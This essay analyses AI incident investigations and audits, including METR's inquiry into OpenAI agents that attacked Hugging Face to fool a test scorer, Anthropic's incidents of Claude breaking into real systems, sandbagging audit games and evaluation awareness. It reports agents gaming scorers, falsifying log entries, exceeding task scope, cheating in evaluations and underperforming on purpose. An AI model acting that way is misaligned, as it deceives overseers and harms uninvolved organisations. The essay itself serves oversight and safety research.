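Other weaknesses were harder to fix. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One of those agents had written an innocent-looking description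 of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught one. Using a model from another developer would have removed this conflict of interest, though not the general unreliability. METR also says the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, which is surely right.

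Nobody on the team could run the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was an understandable safety measure, but it ruled out the reruns that could have separated one cause from another.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, while the investigators' private version had more than a hundred. It also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the gaps METR marks in the text.

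### What the agents were after

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", and a scoring program then checks the result. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, assumed that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal the test solutions.

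In METR's view, the agents instead attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had little need to steal a flag, because they had worked out how to produce the correct one for any of their tasks within hours of starting to exchange messages. They held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way, an idea they had picked up from the published paper on ExploitGym.

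As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks.

(Words like "motive" and "expected" are shorthand here for patterns in the agents' written reasoning and in what they did next. METR's argument doesn't depend on whether there was anything more to it.)

Evidence for the revised motive comes from an AI analyst, which labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want another agent's transcript as a source of answers or as a clue to how the scorer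 had treated it.

I put more weight on the order of events, which doesn't depend on the labels. The agents had a way to produce the flags on 8 July, and hundreds of them joined the attack on 11 July. Stealing a solution might still have helped an agent pass off its flag as honestly won, but only if an honest solution existed, and many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had none.

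The difference matters for prevention. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could have reduced the incentive by keeping answers off the internet. If they were targeting the scorer, hiding the answers would have helped little, but fixing the tasks might have helped a lot.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks.

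OpenAI's figures point the same way. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This is a very strong association, though some of it may be due to how long the agents worked. Agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the board. Running the same agents on a version of ExploitGym without the broken tasks would be a clean test, but outsiders can't do this because they don't have access to the main model.

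Even if the impossible tasks were a necessary cause, they explain only why the agents looked for another way to score, not why so many accepted an attack on an uninvolved company. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, and many wrote beforehand that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

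There were exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

The incident has causes in every category that Ezell and colleagues use. The impossible tasks and the messages from other agents were contextual factors. The false idea about the scorer was an error of understanding, and the agents made an error of decision when they went ahead with an attack that they had themselves called out of scope. The system factors include a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The useful question is which of these causes somebody could have changed,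 and with what trade-offs.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get. Because the prompt and the software changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It shows that the two together can suppress the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the model has lost the tendency.

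### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day METR published its own. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and the agreed terms didn't include checking it. OpenAI had commented on several drafts of METR's report. The two reports agree on which models took part, on the importance of the impossible tasks and on the agents' lack of interest in deceiving human reviewers, as opposed to automatic scorers.

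They differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI still writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". This may be loose wording, since OpenAI also describes agents trying to hide from the scorer how they had obtained a flag. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would get the older explanation.

METR's and OpenAI's accounts also seem to differ on how reliable the records are. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. All were small, obvious trials, though METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if they concern different logs or different runs. An investigator who relies on such transcripts needs to know which explanation is right, but the published reports don't make that clear.

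OpenAI's account covers a longer period, starting in the spring, when agents in training first used shared software to leave each other notes. It reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the test behind the activity. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI also traces the behaviour back into training. After reviewing past runs, it concludes that the main model increasingly probed its environment for ways around obstacles as training went on, and that this sometimes earned it rewards. This is the most important claim in either report for preventing a repetition. No outsider checked it as part of METR's investigation, because the seven questions did not cover training.

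Among the remedies, OpenAI plans to have software read the chains of thought in all work where a model has access to tools, and to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but a monitor whose designers studied an incident should be good at catching that incident, and the next one may look different.

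### Who should investigate

On 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR described what it thinks a proper investigation would involve. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead an inquiry into the worst of them, or at least review it in depth. METR had already documented 44 such cases in a May report, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

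The inquiry would first establish the facts, including whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for root causes, examining whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. It would also assess whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was a narrower one.

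| Access that METR's proposal asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Discussions with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
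| Ideally, experiments that remove part of the training data and compare the results | Outside the agreed questions |

Readers on the forum LessWrong were grateful for the report but unhappy with the terms of the investigation. In the comments under the forum's post about it, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. This reader also asked why nobody outside OpenAI was investigating the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which happened after 13 July. Another reader defended OpenAI, pointing out that it had twice invited the team back when the first data proved insufficient.

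Another commenter argued that the report couldn't count as independent because OpenAI could redact it, and could decline to invite METR next time if it disliked the result. The commenter wanted a neutral party with editorial independence and the sort of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates plane crashes and can legally compel people to hand over evidence. The commenter suggested that if companies won't grant such access voluntarily, legislation should require it for incidents above a certain severity.

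METR had argued for voluntary access in the report, before these comments appeared. It considers early access for outsiders very valuable, while the company is still investigating, and credits OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It also admits worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. That worry influenced some of its decisions in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but METR stands by its conclusions.

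I think this admission is the best argument for the critics. It is honest, and METR's position is reasonable for an organisation that depends on invitations, but an investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to make the same calculation. Such an investigator could also have insisted on a secure way of running the main model. Voluntary access has the advantage of speed. METR's team was at OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed the incident, and a new agency would need technical staff and rules for protecting secrets before it could match that.

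IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about a planned Senate subcommittee investigation and asked it to answer 16 questions by 1 October. The day before that deadline, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate about incidents involving AI agents. Congress can question a company publicly through an inquiry, but an inquiry is not a permanent team of technical investigators.

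The detailed public account of Anthropic's four incidents is the company's own. METR listed a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and an external review of part of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October 2026, but its posts between those dates include no investigation of the four incidents like the one at OpenAI.

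## What the system could reach: tools, access, deployment and security

In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests, Claude had the skill to break into real computer systems, but it could do so only because the test environment was connected to the internet. Sharkey and colleagues count such a connection among a system's affordances, its means of affecting the world. Other affordances include a bank login, a robot arm, and a person who acts on the system's advice.

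A system's affordances depend on how many people use it, what tools they connect it to, and whether it is still learning from its own actions. Guardrails remove affordances. For example, a filter might block certain outputs, or the surrounding software might make an agent ask a human before it spends money or runs code.

### One agent in three situations

Claims about what a system can do often leave out which affordances it would need, so Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capabilities. Contextual capabilities are what a system can do right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its current position. Absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, whether or not it has a way of getting them.

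Suppose a small firm buys an agent to do its bookkeeping.

| Situation | Contextual capabilities | Reachable capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | None | None, because the agent can't load itself |
| Running offline with a folder of invoices | Adds up invoices and drafts payments | Also converts foreign invoices, if it asks the bookkeeper for exchange rates and gets them |
| Running with a browser | Also looks up exchange rates | Also pays suppliers, if it asks the owner for access to the bank account and the owner agrees |

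The agent's absolute capabilities, which include paying suppliers, are the same in all three rows, because neither loading the weights nor adding a browser changes what the network has learned. An auditor who tests the offline version and reports that it can't make payments is right about its contextual capabilities, but the report would mislead an owner who plans to connect the agent to the bank next month.

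The boundary between contextual and reachable capabilities is blurry. In one of Sharkey and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 can't add two six-digit numbers unaided but could browse to an online calculator, so they count the addition as reachable. It could just as naturally count as contextual, because the browser already gives GPT-4 access to the calculator. They also set no time limit on what a system could "eventually" obtain, so an auditor has to supply one, such as "within a ten-hour run, with no help from staff".

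### Why the line between training and deployment isn't enough

Offline training helps show why Sharkey and colleagues prefer to ask about affordances. The developer collects the data beforehand, and the network's output goes only to the algorithm that corrects the network. The network's absolute capabilities may grow enormously while its contextual capabilities remain limited to predicting the next batch of data.

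In online training, a system learns from the results of its own actions. If its environment includes real people or the live internet, training carries much of the risk of deployment. An agent that acts on the open web during training may be more dangerous than a finished translation model that the public uses through a filter.

Companies' rules only partly address this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability in a dangerous area. It requires safeguards during development, regardless of deployment plans, only for models that reach the more extreme "Critical" threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment. This is better than testing once before release, but scheduled evaluations can still miss a new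 tool that someone connects between them.

An advantage of the old line is that anyone can check a release date. But affordances change in small steps, and an auditor can't hold a full review each time an agent gets a new plugin. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit conclusion should state the assumptions it rests on and lapse when they no longer hold. The bookkeeping agent's audit, for example, might assume that the agent has read-only access to the bank. A new spreadsheet tool would then not require a new review, but permission to make payments would.

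### Hard cases for the definitions

Sharkey and colleagues treat a system's databases as part of the system, so the bookkeeping agent becomes a different system if the firm loads a tax manual into the agent's database. If the agent instead finds the same manual online, it has only used an affordance, even though the model may receive the same text in both cases.

The definitions also conflict here. Sharkey and colleagues write that a new prompt or database can change a system's absolute capabilities. But absolute capabilities include anything the system could do given any affordances, and access to a tax manual is an affordance. On a strict reading, the agent had the absolute capability to do taxes before it got the manual.

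A workable rule is to count a document as part of the system if the developer controls it and records it with the version, and as an affordance otherwise. This classification determines whether earlier test results still apply. Loading the manual into the system creates a new version, so the old results no longer apply. If the agent can browse to the manual, the original tests should have accounted for that. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as a database that the system adds to as it runs. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that auditors check such a database continually.

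The phrase "any affordances" causes more serious trouble. Write C(A) for the set of things a system can do with affordances A, and A₀ for the affordances it has now. Then:

- contextual capabilities = C(A₀)
- reachable capabilities = everything in C(A) for any A that the system could obtain, starting from A₀
- absolute capabilities = everything in C(A) for any A in some range

If the range of affordances has no limits, a program that can only print "yes" is absolutely capable of building a bridge, because one conceivable affordance is a machine that builds a bridge whenever it reads "yes". Every system then has every absolute capability, and the term is useless. Excluding tools that do most of a task won't fix this, because that would also exclude the calculator in Sharkey and colleagues' own example, which does all of the adding.

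An auditor can make the term usable by stating the range of tools it covers, for instance all tools that exist now or are likely to exist before the next audit. The result is less absolute than the name suggests, but it can be tested. Giving the same tools to a simple script also helps, because if the script does as well as the AI system, the capability comes from the tools.

The framework draws capabilities and affordances as two "orthogonal" axes, but it also says that they may become positively correlated in very capable systems. These statements are compatible, since different quantities can rise together, as height and weight tend to. Raising a system's capability can sometimes expand its access too, although the two axes suggest that a developer can raise the first without changing the second. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got out of a sealed test environment through a previously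 unknown flaw, and a less capable model might have stayed inside.

An auditor can underestimate the risk from a newer agent by assuming that the environment will contain it as well as it contained an older one. Suppose, for illustration, that the older agent has a 1% chance of getting out of its environment and, once out, a 2% chance of doing serious damage, so the overall risk is 1 in 5,000. The newer agent has a 10% chance of doing serious damage once out. If the auditor assumes that it is no more likely to get out than the older agent, the estimated risk is 1 in 1,000. If it is actually ten times as likely to get out, the risk is 1 in 100.

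It is therefore safer to list the affordances the developer grants separately from those a system or a thief might obtain. The developer can set what it grants regardless of what the system can do, but what a system or a thief might obtain depends partly on capability, so the auditor has to estimate it again for every new model. The two lists correspond roughly to the two audits that examine access.

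### Auditing the access a developer grants

A deployment audit covers the access a developer intends to give. Sharkey and colleagues stress that deployment involves several decisions. The developer decides who gets the system, when, and which functions they get, including whether customers may fine-tune the model, rewrite its standing instructions or replace its database. The auditor uses this plan to test the system with the tools each group of users will have, and checks that the filters work.

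Sharkey and colleagues want developers to release systems in stages, perhaps to trusted evaluators first, with an audit before each wider stage. Publishing the weights deserves the most caution, because the developer can't take them back. Anyone who downloads them can attach new tools and remove the filters, so what the system can do in practice moves closer to its absolute capabilities.

A filter limits a system's affordances, while a trained refusal is a propensity, so they can fail separately even though they look the same to a user. A customer with permission to fine-tune might weaken the refusals without affecting a filter that runs on the developer's computers. An instruction differs from both. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic advises partners who test its models to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".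 The recommended wording gives the model a clear rule but doesn't disable any internet connection it has.

For the bookkeeping agent, a finding might read: "The plan gives the agent read-only access to the bank account. In testing, the same login could also set up payments, which no customer needs at this stage. Release should wait until the bank restricts the login."

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as it did for all such tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

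That is 21% of the runs, but the sample is small, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Nobody had broken in or misconfigured anything, so a check for unauthorised access would have found nothing wrong. An auditor reviewing the deployment would have asked why an exercise on a simulated network needed the real internet. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default.

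### Auditing the access nobody granted

Security audits cover access that the developer never meant to give, whether through theft, intrusion, a mistake or the system's own efforts. Anthropic's rules make a similar distinction between security and deployment. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied a Security Standard to make the weights harder to steal and a Deployment Standard to limit misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the announcement that thezvi quotes in *Claude 4 You*.

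In Anthropic's four incidents, the internet access came from a configuration error, so an auditor who read only the plan would have approved it. An auditor who tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment would have found the error in minutes.

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. It now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, to allow no outside connection except to the model, and to run a monitor that can end the exercise. If two layers each fail one time in a hundred, and fail independently, both will fail together one time in ten thousand. But if one team sets up both the network block and the monitor, one misunderstanding can disable both. The same partner had built all four evaluations that went wrong, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*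 (2026).

Finding the incidents afterwards was hard too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that also had internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million. An initial scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The wider search is reassuring, but because the first one missed a batch, an auditor should ask how a company chose which records to search.

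The usual scale for rating protection against theft of model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, each set by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
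| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in an operation of top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

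Suppose a developer claims to meet SL3. The claim depends on the least protected copy of the weights, because a thief needs only one. The auditor therefore asks for a list of every copy, including backups and intermediate versions, finds out which people and programs can read each one, and hires a team to try to steal the weights. The finding might read: "The inventory lists four copies. We found a fifth on a cluster used for testing, where sixty automated accounts can read it and nobody reviews the logs. The developer does not meet SL3 until it removes or secures this copy."

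Limits on outgoing traffic are worth checking because they can slow down the copying of a large model's weights to an outside machine. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second but more than eleven days at a megabyte per second, which would give the security team a decent chance of noticing.

Anthropic reports that a company-wide effort beginning in April 2026 reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and that its clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It also redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These measures are sensible and close to what RAND recommends, but Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after, so an outsider can't tell which security level the effort achieved.

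RAND's scale also needs to be applied carefully in 2026, because it measures attackers by their people, time and money. AI agents now do a good deal of hacking work, so a given budget buys a stronger attack than it did in 2024. An SL3 audit should probably also count an AI agent with an account on the developer's cluster as an insider, since it has much the same opportunities as a disloyal employee.

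### Use inside the company

Audits that begin with a public release come too late for some of the riskiest uses. A developer's staff can use a new model before outsiders do, and their agents may work on the company's code and infrastructure. If the company never releases the model, no such audit takes place. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover internal deployment, since a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it.

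Internal use raises the same questions as a public release, but about staff. An auditor would ask which of them can start an agent, with what tools, and who sees what it does. Anthropic describes several controls on its own agents. It isolates the most autonomous ones or has classifiers screen their actions, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. In August 2026 it said that it had extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. An auditor would want to know which forms the monitoring still leaves out.

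Anthropic was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An audit finding on internal deployment would look similar. Even without theft or malice, an agent can end up with access that its developer would never give a customer.

The auditor's list should also include outside testers. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its models ran with the fewest safeguards in these evaluations.

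### Real websites and training without the internet

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a site had restricted, and worked around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The public can do little to check that judgement because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses.

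Some of these cases belong to one audit and some to the other. A browser that can read a form can usually submit it, so the case of the sensitive form concerns the access the developer granted. The server flaw is harder to audit because it was on somebody else's computer. A system's reachable capabilities depend on how well other people have protected their websites, which an auditor can't establish by inspecting the developer.

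*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This restriction is blunt, but it can be checked, and it works whatever the model is inclined to do. It also makes the tests less realistic, because a simulated web can't fully show how a model treats the real one, where customers will use it. And a rule for evaluations doesn't cover internal use, where some of the October cases arose.

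On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the main rules for research. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Separately, OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

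The automatic stop is probably the more valuable of the two rules, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff looked into an alert and saw no need to order a stop. Even after a prompt order, a thousand agents that each act once every five seconds can take 7,000 more actions before the last one stops. An auditor could check both rules by opening a harmless connection from inside a training environment and timing what follows.

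Training without internet access isn't necessarily offline in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, because an agent that learns by doing tasks in a simulated environment still acts on that environment and may be able to reach shared software, the program that scores it or other agents. The auditor would need to list these as well, and find out whether the same rules apply to the outside partners who test OpenAI's models.

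## What the system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a system can do. A propensity, as Sharkey and colleagues define it, is a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. Their example is GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which usually refused politely when users asked for harmful content but could produce the same content when jailbroken. When AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection, the model affected real organisations outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. One such run would have been enough to show that it can do this, and the nine also give some evidence of how often it does so in that setting.

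An auditor has to test capabilities and propensities differently. A system has a capability if there is any way to get it to do something, so one genuine success proves the capability exists. No set of tests can prove that a capability is absent, because a prompt or tool the auditor hasn't tried might still work. A propensity is how often the system does something across the situations it will encounter, so the auditor needs a representative sample of those situations to measure it.

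Even a success needs checking, because a model that guesses on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. Nobody writes working attack software by guessing, so one success is enough to show that a model can do it, though not that it can do it reliably. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts will probably fail all ten of an auditor's trials, but a criminal who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

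The system may also have cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated target, within set rules. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to break the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that weren't the target or probed the scoring software for the answer. A cheat that works makes a model look more capable than it is, so AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a score. Asking the model is a poor substitute for this, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

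In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Impossible tasks also preceded the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor should probably check that a test is solvable before drawing strong conclusions from how a model fails it.

### What ten thousand clean trials leave open

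Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot *n* requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3

| Clean trials | Failure rate they still allow | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
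|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | up to 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | up to 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but an auditor with 10,000 clean trials can't rule out 30,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are instructions for making a pathogen. No auditor is going to run and check 300 million trials to lower the bound.

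The formula also gives too low a bound, because real trials are rarely independent. Test writers tend to invent a scenario and then vary the names, wording or language. If the 10,000 trials are 100 variants each of 100 scenarios, and all the variants of a scenario pass or fail together, the auditor effectively has 100 trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With *m* = 100 and even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 trials are equivalent to about 917 independent ones, and the bound is 0.33%.

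The bound also does not cover requests that differ from those in the sample. Real users paste in half-finished code, change subject midway, and share any trick that gets around a refusal, so a rare prompt can become common within a day.

The obvious remedy is to test on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the share of bad replies to forecast the failure rate after release, and can later check the forecast against the actual rate. They did this for several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations and checking for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

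The forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts gave the right direction in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In one of these forecasts, Williams and colleagues predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums in its web browser while acting as if it had run a search, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between their simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

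The sample also left out business customers, traffic from outside developers' software, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attachment. These exclusions matter because agents with tools can do the most damage.

Rare disasters are even harder to detect. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, but at 100 million conversations a day it would happen about ten times a day. Random samples of real traffic therefore suit common failures, while auditors have to search for rare, severe ones with prompts designed to provoke them.

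Outside auditors usually don't have access to a company's private user conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. That is accurate enough to roughly rank a chatbot's risks, and outsiders can do it without asking the company's permission. This approach hasn't yet had a similar test for agents.

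### Elicitation and deliberate underperformance

When a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. Elicitation means trying to find the upper limit of what a system can do. Testers rewrite the prompt, add worked examples, allow many attempts and give the model tools, such as a program for running code. They can also fine-tune it on examples of the task. More effort can only raise the estimate of what the model can do, so a failure means little unless the testers also report how hard they tried.

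A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's research, models could do this when prompted, but AISI had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors would notice models trained to hide their abilities. A "red team" at AISI prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To confirm that the ability was still there, the red team required each of these two models to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives,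 to attract false suspicion.

A "blue team" then had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but it couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

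The same training was much better at restoring the hidden ability. Training on a single correct worked example from the test brought both underperformers back to full performance. Prompting didn't do this reliably, and training on different tests or against refusals didn't work. But the worked examples sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

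This doesn't matter for many audits. An auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could be can fine-tune it and measure what it does afterwards, without knowing why it did worse before. Fine-tuning is much less help in finding out whether somebody has rigged the test. Either way, the experiment is a good reason to let auditors fine-tune models, which ordinary customer access may not allow.

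One worked example will not necessarily fix every model that underperforms. The red team deliberately built the fault into the two models, both based on the same open model, Llama 3.3. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be harder to restore full performance in a model that underperforms because of goals that emerged in training. They also used tests with clear right answers and took the worked examples from a stronger model. A human expert would have to write the examples for the strongest model in the world, and there are some dangerous tasks for which nobody should write them.

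### Telling a test from real use

A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests by giving them 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

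Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest, so the models of December 2026 probably do better.

Some apparent awareness comes from how researchers build the test. Li and colleagues had six models write transcripts of real use and judge one another's, and all six generally found conversations written by Claude more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models under test. Li and colleagues adjust for this and treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, which assumes that the models answered honestly.

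Williams and colleagues found a starker contrast when they asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts. In every group of standard tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs as tests, but it gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations. The cues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". It labelled 5.1% of replies generated from real conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real traffic, which is another point in favour of that method.

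To see how much this could matter, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of tests and 0.95% of real conversations, a rate 95 times higher.

Actual models needn't behave like this, because a model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on test scores can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. There is some causal evidence that awareness changes behaviour. In experiments described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and removing that reasoning could increase covert actions. This is a particular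 problem for tests of scheming, because a low rate may partly reflect the model's ability to recognise the test.

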